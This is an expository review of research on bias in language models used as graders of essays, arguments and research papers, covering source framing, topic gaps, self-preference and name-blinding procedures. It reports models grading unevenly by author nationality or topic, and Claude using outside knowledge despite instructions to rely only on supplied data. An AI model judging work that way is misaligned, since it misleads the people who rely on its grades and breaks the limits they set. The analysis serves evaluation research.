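The grader in this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also a model reviewer, and Anthropic checked its grades against those of other models. On even-handedness, it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of a sample of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The results therefore don't depend much on which of these models does the grading. However, models that learned from similar text may share a political leaning, and their agreement would not rule this out.

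### Models as graders of opposing positions

Few experiments have models grade finished texts from opposing sides. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) reports that models preferred Democratic to Republican positions in political articles they had written themselves. On economic subjects, Chinese models preferred socialist to capitalist positions, while Western models showed no consistent trend. The models may have written better articles for the side they preferred, so the preference could reflect a real difference in quality.

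Other studies use models to detect bias and treat the judge's own leaning as a risk to control. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had models rate the neutrality of encyclopedia articles using eight conditions, such as presenting all significant viewpoints in proportion. The researchers chose judges partly for their different political tendencies, so that a leaning common to most models would be less likely to decide the outcome. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared responses to the same task about two different countries and scored any difference in treatment from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. Two people rated 50 of the pairs without seeing the judge's scores, as one of three checks on whether it favored particular countries. These precautions are sensible, but a neutrality score doesn't measure the strength of an argument. The most direct evidence on how models grade arguments is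 still Zahraei and colleagues' finding that trained beliefs sway ratings of persuasive writing.

### The same statement from a different author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied the stated source of a text while keeping the text the same. They had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in all. The four models then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions. One condition named no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

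When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing a text to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models, most of all for DeepSeek Reasoner, a model from a Chinese company. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

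DeepSeek gave one statement in favor of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". In its reasoning, the model wrote that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements when they were attributed to a person from China.

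Removing the author's nationality from the context removes this effect. A fresh instance still responds to the text itself, and the Taiwan statements stood out there too. With no source named, DeepSeek's average agreement was 91.7% with its own statements on Taiwan and 56.3% with Grok 2's. The difference may come from the positions the statements took, since Grok 2 had written in favor of independence in the examples that Germani and Spitale examined.

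Differences between writers can also have other causes. On the structure of healthcare systems, o3-mini agreed less with Grok 2's statements than with its own, and the two models had argued for different systems. But Grok 2 also agreed less with its own statements than with any other writer's, which suggests that something about the writing lowered the ratings.

Germani and Spitale's ratings measure the models' agreement with a text, which is different from its quality. A good reviewer can reject an essay's conclusion and still give it high marks for its evidence and reasoning. The ratings show which positions the models agree with and how much a source label can change that agreement, but not how many marks an essay would lose for arguing against those positions.

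### Rival schools in sociology

Scholars in some academic fields disagree about what counts as good work. *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?* (Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda, 2025) studies pairs of competing paradigms in sociology. A paradigm is a shared set of beliefs and methods that defines what a school of thought accepts as knowledge. Positivists, for example, use surveys and experiments to look for regularities in society, while postmodernists hold that no neutral standpoint exists from which to do this.

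ChatGPT supplied eight pairs of rival paradigms and the database searches for finding each side's articles. The researchers would normally consider it unacceptable to rely on ChatGPT for this, but they wanted paradigms that the model certainly had information about. They collected 1,490 articles and had ChatGPT score each title and abstract for quality, using the guidelines of the Research Excellence Framework. One prompt was neutral. In others, the researchers told the model that it followed the article's paradigm or the rival one, and in the antagonistic versions they added that it opposed the other side.

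The model scored articles highest when told to follow their paradigm and lowest when told to be an antagonistic follower of the rival one. Compared with the neutral prompt, the prompt to follow the article's own paradigm raised scores only slightly, while the antagonistic prompt lowered them substantially in some cases. The small increase could mean that the neutral prompt already gives each school a sympathetic reading, or that telling the model to follow a paradigm does little. A second study with five more tightly defined pairs supplemented the first, but all the evidence comes from one field and one model.

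The experiment shows that instructions can make a model favor one school. It doesn't show whether a fresh instance with neutral instructions does, because that would require articles of equal quality from both schools. It is hard to agree on what equal quality means here. Thelwall and colleagues point out that the guidelines' criterion of rigour can mean reproducibility, which suits positivists, or can include reflexivity and contextual richness, which suit interpretive work. A measure of quality taken from one school will hide any preference the model shares with that school, just as expert scores can.

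### From syllogisms to essays

A reviewer can make the same mistake with a report as with the syllogism about roses. Suppose the questionnaire report finds that students who sleep more get better grades, and concludes that sleep improves grades. In a second version, students who sleep less get better grades, and the report concludes that sleeping less improves grades. Both versions infer a cause from a correlation without ruling out that some other difference between the students affects both sleep and grades. A reviewer with a content effect would object to this flaw in the second version but overlook it in the first.

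Even models that do well on syllogisms may favor believable conclusions when they grade essays. Among Poddar and colleagues' 14 models, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller gaps, though the strictness of some weak models inflates that relationship. If models fall back on believability when an argument is too hard to check, strong models may do so with essays, as weak models do with syllogisms. No experiment has established this. The evidence from syllogisms makes a content effect in essay grading plausible, but it isn't a reliable guide to the size of that effect.

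An essay's grade should depend on more than validity. A valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise, so a reviewer who knows that whales don't walk is right to question the premise "All mammals walk". On contested questions, however, a reviewer can't assume that the conclusion is false.

The content effect also differs from a topic prior because it depends on what a text concludes, while the residual topic prior b(t) depends on what the text is about. Suppose a model gives good essays on other topics 3.0, but gives good essays in favor of rent control 3.3 and equally good essays against it 2.7. If the two kinds are equally common, they average 3.0, so b(t) is zero for rent control even though every essay against it loses 0.3 points. This bias can violate even the weak requirement that essays be ranked correctly within a topic, because a mediocre essay on the favored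 side may outscore a better one on the other. Conversely, a model may give all questionnaire studies low scores regardless of their conclusions.

Defenders of model reviewers could argue that reasoning has nearly solved the problem. The best models in Poddar and colleagues' test had gaps of 1 or 2 points, and step-by-step reasoning reduced CE to almost nothing in several of Bertolazzi and colleagues' models. A model that can ignore its beliefs about whales when judging a syllogism may also be able to ignore its beliefs about rent control when grading an essay.

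But a model can check a syllogism by following a procedure that settles the answer, and most reviews have no such procedure. *DERELAB* suggests that thinking mode may help because it lets the model work out how the information is structured. An essay on rent control has no complete structure of that kind. The reviewer has to decide whether a study of one city applies to another and whether the author has answered the main objection, and prior beliefs can influence both decisions. Longer reasoning may then only produce a more detailed defense of the first impression.

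Outside formal logic, the evidence on whether reasoning before answering helps is mixed. Anthropic found that extended thinking didn't significantly improve the even-handedness of its Claude models, but scores near 95% left little room for improvement. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, DeepSeek Reasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was the model most affected by Chinese authorship, while o3-mini, another reasoning model, was much less affected. On Ozeki and colleagues' single-premise inferences about duties, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 84.2% to 85.3%, while worked examples raised it to 97.0%. They attribute the small gain from step-by-step prompting to new errors that the written steps often introduced.

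The good results in logic apply best to review questions with definite answers, such as whether the percentages in a table add up or whether a conclusion contradicts an earlier statement.

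## Do models score some research topics higher than others?

Language models give articles on some research topics higher average scores than articles on others. The clearest evidence is Thelwall's study of health and life-science articles, the source of the example of viruses and questionnaires. Showing that the topic causes the difference is much harder, because a research article has no known correct score, whereas a syllogism has a known correct answer.

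### 73,489 articles and two models

Thelwall took the 15 largest life-science journals of the publisher MDPI and randomly selected 5,000 articles published in each from 2020 to 2023, except for *Medicina*, which had only 3,489. Using a single publisher avoided differences between publishers, and stopping at 2023 excluded most articles written with the help of language models.

Two models, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Gemma 3 27B from Google, scored the articles. Each model gave every article five scores based on its title and abstract and five based on its full text without the references, for a total of nearly 1.5 million scores.

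Thelwall didn't choose topics in advance. He split the articles at the median of their average scores and tested, word by word, whether a word was more common in the higher-scoring or the lower-scoring half. His test statistic was chi-squared, which for two groups is

χ² = (p₁ − p₂)² / [p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of higher-scoring and lower-scoring articles that contain the word, p is the share of all articles that contain it, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of articles in the two groups.

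When GPT-OSS scored abstracts, "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring articles and 3.2% of the lower-scoring ones. It appeared in 4,464 articles altogether, or 6.1%. With about 36,700 articles in each half, the formula gives

0.055² / (0.061 × 0.939 × 2/36,700) ≈ 970

Thelwall's exact figure is 973. For a single word, anything above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

A large chi-squared is strong evidence of a difference, but the difference may be modest. About three quarters of the articles containing "virus" were in the higher-scoring half. "Students" was more lopsided, with about four fifths of its articles in the lower half, but its chi-squared was only 371 because the word appeared in 773 articles. Neither chi-squared nor these shares measure the gap in points, but the journal averages give a rough idea of it. On the scale from 1 to 4, GPT-OSS's average scores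 for abstracts ranged from 2.21 for *Medicina* to 2.69 for the journal *Viruses*.

Testing thousands of words is bound to produce some false positives, so Thelwall applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. This controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, though Thelwall describes it as preserving the family-wise p-value, which concerns the chance of even one false positive in the whole set. At a false discovery rate of 5%, a list of 200 words could contain about ten false positives. This hardly matters for "virus", since a chi-squared above about 25 would still be significant after a strict correction for 100,000 tests. It matters more for words that reached significance in only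 one journal. Thelwall also notes that sets of similar articles by one research team violate the test's assumption of independence.

### Molecules above patients

Besides viruses, GPT-OSS gave higher scores to texts about cells, genes, genomes, mice and proteins. Words about questionnaires, hospitals, patients and students were more common in the lower-scoring half. Among phrases of up to three words, "cryo-EM", a method of imaging molecules at very high resolution, had the highest average score, and "dental students" had one of the lowest.

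Thelwall also had a program sort the articles into 25 clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. The virus cluster scored highest, while articles on Covid-19 and health scored lowest. Covid-19 is a viral disease, so a general bias toward virus research can't explain both results. Molecular research seems to score higher than research on people.

Earlier studies that Thelwall cites found similar patterns with ChatGPT-4o mini. In tourism research, articles with surveys scored lower and those with theories and advanced statistics scored higher. In library science, research about students scored lower. In clinical medicine, the model favored theoretical biology over studies of patients, compared with the average scores that experts gave the authors' departments. The medical result is the most informative because it includes a measure of quality, although a department's average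 is a crude estimate of one article's quality.

The pattern may be justified. Thelwall suggests that laboratory biology tends to be openly original, whereas health research can be conservative and focus on robustness and benefit to society. Health research would then score lower because the model was told to reward originality. As with education research, experts who applied the same criteria in the UK's 2021 assessment seem to have given lower scores to surveys and to clinical research with patients.

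Without expert scores for the 73,489 articles, nobody can say how much of the gap would remain between articles of equal quality. Expert scores would help, but they may not be comparable across topics. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) analyses 50,289 papers on 219 topics submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Among papers with a reviewer score of about 5.0 in 2026, the median difference between two topics in the chance of acceptance was 6.2 percentage points. Different groups of reviewers judge different topics, and the conference has no procedure for putting their scores on a common scale.

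### Comparisons within a journal

Differences between journals could also produce a topic gap. If *Viruses* selects its articles more strictly than *Healthcare*, articles about viruses will deserve higher scores on average. Thelwall therefore repeated the GPT-OSS test separately for each journal.

General words recurred across the most journals. "We" was associated with higher scores in 11 of the 15 journals, and "study" with lower scores in 11. Topic words recurred less, partly because few journals cover any one topic. "Genes" and "mice" were associated with higher scores in four journals, "patients" with lower scores in six, and "students" with lower scores in three. Of the two words in the opening example, "questionnaire" was associated with lower scores in only two journals, and "virus" with higher scores in only one.

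Thelwall considers the within-journal evidence the least likely to be confounded, especially if articles in one journal tend to have similar quality. But the comparison requires a stronger assumption, that every topic within a journal has the same average quality. His word lists give some reason to doubt this. "Adjusted", "cohort" and "multivariable" were associated with higher scores in three or four journals, while "pilot", "single-center" and "retrospective" were associated with lower scores in three to six. These words describe how a study was done, and a rigorous reviewer should usually prefer a large study that adjusts for other causes to a pilot at one hospital. If research on patients includes more of the small studies, a lower average score for it is partly correct.

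In one journal, the words "qualitative", "interviews" and "themes" were each associated with higher scores. This doesn't fit a general bias against research based on asking people questions.

### When two models disagree

Thelwall's next comparison doesn't need a separate measure of quality, because if two models estimate the quality of the same articles and rank the topics differently, at least one must be wrong about some topic.

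The two models' average scores for the 15 journals had a correlation of at least 0.93, whichever inputs Thelwall compared. To find where the models differed, he subtracted Gemma's score from GPT-OSS's for each article and repeated the word test on the differences. GPT-OSS gave relatively higher scores to articles on viruses and genomes and to those that mentioned China, while Gemma did so for articles on machine learning and randomized trials. The word "learning", for instance, appeared in 4.2% of the articles that Gemma favored and 2.0% of those that GPT-OSS favored.

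Thelwall concludes that at least one model has a bias, but a difference in how widely the models spread their scores could produce some of the same results. Suppose that GPT-OSS scores every article correctly and that Gemma moves each score halfway towards 2.5. If virus articles have an average quality of 2.9 and patient articles 2.3, GPT-OSS gives them 2.9 and 2.3, and Gemma gives them 2.7 and 2.4. GPT-OSS then scores virus articles 0.2 higher than Gemma does and patient articles 0.1 lower, which would look like topic bias even though neither model has used the topic. The real models do differ somewhat in this way. The journal averages for abstracts span 0.48 points for GPT-OSS and 0.38 for Gemma.

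Two details in Thelwall's data suggest that scale isn't the whole explanation. The word "prevalence" was more common among articles that Gemma scored low. If GPT-OSS merely spread its scores more widely, it should have scored those articles lower still, but it scored them relatively high. The two models also ranked some journals in a different order by average score, which stretching a scale evenly cannot do. When scoring from abstracts, GPT-OSS put *Agronomy* above *Nutrients* (2.447 to 2.426), while Gemma put *Nutrients* first (2.707 to 2.668). These gaps are only a few hundredths of a point, though, and Thelwall doesn't test the reversals for significance.

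The models may also be estimating different things. Thelwall suggests that Gemma might give more weight to rigour. Two reviewers who weigh rigour and originality differently can disagree about randomized trials without either being biased about the subject.

Even proof that the two models disagree would not show which one is biased. Both scored virus research high and questionnaire research low, but they may share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the scores are fair. Thelwall adds that larger models seem to differ less from one another, so the leading systems of 2026 may disagree less.

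### Abstracts and full texts

Comparing a model's scores for abstracts with its scores for full texts can reveal errors within that model. Suppose an abstract leaves a reviewer 60% confident that an article deserves a 3 and 40% confident that it deserves a 2. The best estimate is 2.6. If the reviewer then reads the full texts of many such articles and judges them correctly, 60% will get a 3 and 40% a 2. The individual scores change, but their average is still 2.6.

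This is the law of iterated expectations. Let A be the abstract, F the full text and q the quality. A calibrated score is the best estimate from what the reviewer has read, so it is E[q | A] for the abstract and E[q | A, F] for the full text. Then

E[ E[q | A, F] | A ] = E[q | A]

The abstract already makes the topic clear, so scores based on abstracts and scores based on full texts should have the same average within every topic. In Thelwall's data, however, using the full text raised the average for every journal.

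| Journal | Rise in GPT-OSS's average | Rise in Gemma's average |
|---|---|---|
| *Diagnostics* | 0.102 | 0.229 |
| *Medicina* | 0.137 | 0.214 |
| *Agronomy* | 0.132 | 0.325 |
| *Foods* | 0.178 | 0.310 |
| All 15 journals | 0.149 | 0.254 |

The overall rise alone shows that at least one kind of score is not calibrated. The rise also affected the comparison between topics, because Gemma's average rose by 0.325 for *Agronomy* and 0.214 for *Medicina*, so the choice of input changed the gap between the two journals by about a tenth of a point. General leniency towards longer texts could explain a rise in both journals, but it would not have changed the gap if it applied equally to each.

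The word tests gave a similar result. With both models, articles that mentioned patients gained less from the full text than other articles did. For Gemma, "patients" appeared in 31.9% of the articles that did relatively better on their abstracts and 22.2% of those that did relatively better on their full texts. "Soil" showed the opposite pattern, appearing in 2.8% of the first group and 5.3% of the second.

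A failure of this kind is evidence of miscalibration that varies with topic if the model is estimating the quality of the whole article in both cases. If it instead grades an abstract as a piece of writing, the two averages can differ. Thelwall infers from the differences that each model is biased with at least one input, but the differences don't show which input gives the fairer scores. He reports that, in earlier research, using full texts has not brought model scores closer to expert scores.

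A model can pass this test and still have a topic prior, because a fixed deduction for a topic cancels out here, as it does when only the context changes.

### Style and country names

Many of the words associated with low scores are unrelated to an article's subject. In GPT-OSS's results, "objectives" appeared in 8.0% of the lower-scoring articles and 2.5% of the higher-scoring ones. "Materials", "methods" and "conclusions" followed the same pattern. All four words are typical headings in structured abstracts, which some journals require. "Was" and "were" were also associated with low scores, while "we" and "here", as in "Here we show", were associated with high ones.

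If structured abstracts are more common in clinical research, a model that gives lower scores to abstracts with headings would appear to give lower scores to research on patients. Suppose that headings lower a score by 0.2, and that 80% of patient abstracts and 20% of virus abstracts have them. Patient abstracts will then score 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12 lower on average, even if the subject has no effect. Headings could also appear to lower scores only because patient research gets lower ones. Comparing words one at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

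Style words aren't proof of unfairness either. Articles written in the first person also tended to get higher scores from experts in the 2021 assessment, which Thelwall thinks may be because successful or medical researchers use it. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) therefore studies style separately, relating ChatGPT's scores to the readability, complexity and length of abstracts in many fields.

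*LLM-REVal* gives more direct evidence that wording affects scores. The researchers had a language model rephrase human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. With 40% of the text rephrased, papers that began at an average of 5.69 out of 10 rose to 5.94. If papers in two fields differ in style as much as the original and rephrased versions did, their scores could differ by this much even if topic had no effect.

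GPT-OSS's scores were below average for articles that mentioned Romania or Saudi Arabia, which is similarly hard to interpret. A country's name usually indicates where the researchers worked or collected data. The low scores could reflect weaker studies, a type of study that is common in those countries, or a prejudice about the countries. The two models also disagreed over China, and Thelwall mentions political associations in either model as one possible cause.

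### Papers on risk and fairness

The claim that model reviewers undervalue research on risk, bias and fairness comes mainly from *LLM-REVal* (October 2025). Its researchers sampled 100 human-written ICLR papers, ten on each of ten topics such as code generation, hallucination and image generation. They ran the papers through a review program in which DeepSeek-R1 played three reviewers, the authors who reply to them and the chair who sums up. The program averaged seven scores per paper and accepted those that averaged at least 6.

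To validate the program, the researchers ran it on 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, half of them rejected papers with official scores from 1 to 4 and half accepted papers with scores from 6 to 9. The program's scores correlated with the human reviewers' at r = 0.50, so the human scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the program's. Leaving out papers with middling scores probably raised the correlation, because clearly good and clearly bad papers are the easiest to tell apart. A program this imprecise will score some papers much too low for reasons unrelated to their topic.

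The researchers revised the rejected papers up to five times in response to the program's reviews, and about 5% of the human-written papers still fell short. When they examined the low-scoring papers, they found that a disproportionate number dealt with biases, risks, adversarial attacks and limitations, although neither fairness nor risk was one of the ten topics. The papers that the program kept rejecting had scored about 5 out of 10 in the real ICLR reviews, and the conference had accepted one of them.

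*LLM-REVal* takes this as a sign that the program undervalued work that experts found valuable, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the group was only about five papers and the conference seems to have turned down most of them too. The program's average for the persistently rejected papers ranged from 5.49 to 5.74 across the revisions, which is no lower than the human scores. They look undervalued only compared with the program's average of 5.94 for all the human-written papers.

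The study's other evidence is that human-written papers with more negative keywords in their abstracts got lower scores. The keyword list includes "bias", "risk" and "stereotypes", but also "gap", "challenging", "sparsity" and "sensitivity", which could appear in an abstract on almost any subject. The keyword count therefore measures something closer to vocabulary than to topic.

In the machine-written papers on the same topics, whose tone stayed positive, these words were associated with higher scores instead, so the researchers conclude that negative framing is the likely problem. However, they also state that sentiment polarity in the human-written papers rose with the number of negative keywords, which would contradict their explanation unless a higher polarity means a more negative tone. Either way, the opposite trends in the two groups are hard to explain by a simple bias against the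 topics.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, suggests otherwise. It compared GPT-5-mini's ratings of 991 ICLR papers with those of human reviewers. In "General Machine Learning" and "Reinforcement Learning", more than half of the model's ratings were within about a point of the human average. In "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", "Theory" and "Optimization", more of them were at least a point above it. Research on fairness would probably belong to the social track, where the model gave higher ratings than people did.

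Here too, a difference in how models and people use the rating scale could produce this result without any preference for social research. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that three more recent models used a narrower part of the scale than human reviewers did. A model that rarely gives low ratings will exceed the human score most often on the track with the most papers that people rated low. Ruling this out would require comparing papers from different tracks that received the same human score.

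### Familiarity as an explanation

Topic gaps may arise because models have learned more about some subjects than others. The wording of texts on well-covered subjects would then be easier for a model to predict, and the model might score those texts higher for that reason. This tendency is called familiarity preference.

Researchers measure predictability by perplexity. For a text made of N pieces x₁ to x_N, it is

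PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each piece after reading the ones before it. If a model gives the four pieces of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. That is the value the text would have if four continuations had been equally likely at every step. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and the same text can have different perplexities in different models.

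*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. The dataset has 16 summaries of each of 100 articles, rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers measured perplexity with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as a substitute for GPT-4. The table gives the average perplexity of the summaries and of their source articles at each coherence rating.

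| Coherence rating | Summaries rated by GPT-4 | Summaries rated by experts | Source articles, GPT-4's ratings | Source articles, experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The summaries that experts rated highest were slightly more predictable than those they rated low, so predictability may be slightly related to real quality. The difference in predictability between summaries rated 2 and those rated 5 was much larger for GPT-4 (2.81) than for the experts (0.44).

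GPT-4 gave higher ratings to summaries of more predictable articles, while the experts' ratings showed no such trend. This is the experiment's closest evidence of a topic effect, but Stureborg and colleagues did not compare subjects, and an article can be predictable because of its style as well as its subject. A summary may also borrow wording from a predictable article, which would make the summary itself more predictable.

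Later work has mostly used familiarity to explain why models favor their own writing, an idea that Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested it on families of related models. Answers from a judge's own family were much more predictable to the judge, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for answers from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated preference for the judge's own family by 61%. This is the strongest support for the familiarity explanation among the newer studies, but it doesn't establish a cause, because some other property of an answer, such as its quality, could make it both more predictable and more highly rated.

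Other results limit how much familiarity can explain. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models still favored their own output when the comparison included only the most predictable quarter of answers. The preference was clear in a coding test (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference) and almost absent in a health test (1.03). *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that the stated author changed the scores of identical material, which familiarity with the wording cannot explain.

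Creative writing provides a counterexample, in which model judges preferred the less predictable text. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that model judges preferred stories by reasoning models in 98.3% of pairs, compared with 55.2% for human readers. Those stories had higher perplexity when measured with Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges. The judges also tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which suggests that style can matter independently of familiarity.

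Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, separated predictability from another property of a text, the language it is written in. Model judges chose between two answers to a question, one correct and one incorrect, often in different languages. In the main example, a 14-billion-parameter judge called M-Prometheus, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. The researchers then fitted

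y = β₀ + β₁Δppl + γ(language)

where y is the judge's preference for the first answer, Δppl is the difference in log perplexity and γ is a separate effect for each pair of languages. The language effects improved the fit, most of all for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues caution that errors in their perplexity measurements could make the role of language look larger than it is. Replacing languages with research topics would turn this into a test of whether a topic gap goes beyond familiarity, but it would also need a measure of quality.

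Familiarity could explain Thelwall's results only if the model's training data contained more text on the favored topics, this made articles on those topics more predictable, and the model scored predictable articles higher than less predictable ones of equal quality. Stureborg and colleagues' results are relevant to the third condition, but only for news summaries. None of these studies establishes the first two conditions for research topics.

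Thelwall suggests training data only as a possible reason why the models he tested disagree. OpenAI describes GPT-OSS's data as mostly English with an emphasis on science and technology, and Google describes Gemma's as multilingual and including more than text. Neither description is detailed enough to compare how much virus research or machine learning each dataset contains.

Some of Thelwall's results seem to conflict with the familiarity explanation. Phrases such as "materials and methods" and "statistically significant" are common in scientific writing, so they should be easy for a model to predict, yet the words in them were associated with low scores, while "novel" was associated with high ones. Because both models' weights are public, researchers could calculate the perplexity of all 73,489 abstracts and check whether the favored topics are more predictable.

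## What does hiding names from the model reveal?

Thelwall couldn't change an article's topic without rewriting the article. But in a table of data, the subject may be only a name in one column, so a researcher can replace each name with a code, leave the numbers unchanged and see whether the model's verdict differs. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for tasks in which a language model ranks named things, such as genes or companies.

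### The procedure

1. Choose the identifiers to hide. These are names that some training texts mention far more often than others, such as gene symbols, stock tickers or authors. Column headings, units and numbers stay.
2. Give each name a code, such as Gene_088, and use the same code wherever the name appears, so that the model can still connect facts from different tables.
3. Look for other features that give the identity away, and rescale them, group them into ranges or delete them. A company's sector and market value together identify most of the largest companies.
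4. Shuffle the rows.
5. Give the coded table to one fresh instance and the same table with real names to another.
6. Translate the codes back into names and compare the two rankings and the reasons given for them.

The comparison is meant to show how much the gene names affect the ranking. Cuccarese doesn't claim that the coded ranking is better, since a model's background information about a gene may be true and relevant.

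### Genes with and without names

Cuccarese had Claude rank possible drug targets for four cancers. For each cancer, a scoring program selected 100 genes, and Claude picked the best 20. Its instructions were to use only seven numbers given for each gene, such as how often the gene is mutated in tumors.

| Cancer | Genes on both top-20 lists | Approved drug targets found, with codes and with names |
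|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukemia | 18 | 6 of 6 both times |
| Pancreatic cancer | 16 | 1 of 1 both times |
| Colorectal cancer (one subtype) | 18 | 1 of 1 both times |
| Glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 15 | 3 of 3 both times |

The lists overlapped by 84% on average, so hiding the names replaced about three of the 20 genes. It did not change the recovery of approved targets, but this measure was very unlikely to detect a difference, because there were only eleven targets and the scoring program that selected the genes had been developed to rank approved targets highly.

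In Cuccarese's examples, Claude ranked well-known genes higher and obscure ones lower when it saw their names. In glioblastoma, PTEN rose from 15th to 3rd, while DPP8, which had the strongest scores on three of the features, dropped from 3rd to 9th. Cuccarese infers that names matter more when the data don't clearly separate the candidates. Four cancers are too few to establish this, and although he rates the colorectal data as less clear than the leukemia data, both gave the same overlap.

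KRAS, a gene that is often mutated in colorectal cancer, ranked fifth as Gene_088 and first under its own name. In the coded version, Claude cited the gene's mutation frequency of 42.1% and other supplied numbers. In the named version, it also cited "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", meaning that drugs against the gene's protein already exist. This is true but isn't in the data, so Claude had used outside knowledge despite its instructions. That fact may not be what moved KRAS to first place, because a model's stated reasons may not match how it produced the ranking.

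The code may not have hidden KRAS completely. Cuccarese warns that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies the gene, yet the coded table included that figure. His paper also gives a second version of the coded justification, which mentions the "GTPase domain" and a mutation hotspot at codon 12. Both are facts about KRAS that are not in the seven features. That version gives the frequency as 38%, so it may come from another run or contain an error. If Claude recognized the gene, memory influenced both rankings, and the comparison understates memory's effect.

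### Company shares and the missing repeat

In a second test, the model picked the 20 most attractive value investments from about 500 large US companies, using figures on price, growth, profitability and dividends. Cuccarese rescaled the figures to make companies harder to recognize and hid only the ticker symbols. He ran the comparison with five random seeds, which determine the shuffling. The coded and named lists shared 13 companies on average (range 12 to 14), so about 35% of the recommendations changed.

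Part of this difference may be run-to-run variation. Cuccarese doesn't report how much two coded lists or two named lists differ from each other, so neither test has a baseline for this variation. The gene test used a single pair of runs per cancer, which he lists as a limitation. The gap between coded and named lists is stable across the five seeds, but random variation alone could produce a stable gap.

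Let O be the average number of companies that two lists share. A test with repeats could then estimate

effect of names = ½ × [O(coded, coded) + O(named, named)] − O(coded, named)

If two coded lists of 20 companies share 17, and two named lists also share 17, noise accounts for about three differences between lists. If a coded list and a named list share only 13, they differ by seven companies, so revealing the names accounts for about four of those differences. If lists of the same kind also share only 13, the names have no measurable effect on the overlap.

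The direction of the changes is weak evidence against pure noise. The tickers of Elevance Health and Cigna rose in four of the five named runs, and Coterra's fell in three. If a ticker were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, it would have a 19% chance (6/32) of rising in at least four of the five. Among the many companies near the top of the list, a few would do so by chance.

### Three levels of blinding for prose

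In the gene table, the gene is the topic, and a code hides it without changing any of the numbers. An essay or a research paper has no single label of this kind. Consider this invented paragraph:

"Following Keller's survey at Lakeside University, we gave 200 nursing students the Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index. Their scores correlated with their exam grades at r = −0.31. We conclude that better sleep improves grades."

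An evaluator could blind it at three levels.

| What the evaluator hides | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Names of people and institutions | Following Author 1's survey at University 1, we gave 200 nursing students the Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index. Their scores correlated with their exam grades at r = −0.31. We conclude that better sleep improves grades. |
| Technical terms as well | Following Author 1's survey at University 1, we gave 200 members of Group 1 Instrument 1. Their scores correlated with Outcome 1 at r = −0.31. We conclude that better Condition 1 improves Outcome 1. |
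| The whole subject | The authors measured two characteristics of 200 people, found a moderate correlation and concluded that one causes the other. |

The first level hides the names of Keller and the university but leaves the topic visible. A model that tends to give questionnaire studies low scores can still do so. Comparing this version with the original therefore measures only the effect of the names.

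The second level hides most of the topic, along with information the reviewer needs. On the Pittsburgh index, a higher score means worse sleep, so the negative correlation fits the conclusion. A reviewer that sees only "Instrument 1" lacks this information and may object that the result contradicts the conclusion. It also can't point out that exam stress might harm both sleep and grades.

At the third level, the reviewer can still see that a correlation doesn't establish a cause, but it can't assess the paragraph's originality or importance. It also grades a summary whose writer has already decided which details matter. This level suits checking the logic, much as nonsense words suited Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms. A topic swap, which gives the argument a new subject, leaves more for the reviewer to judge.

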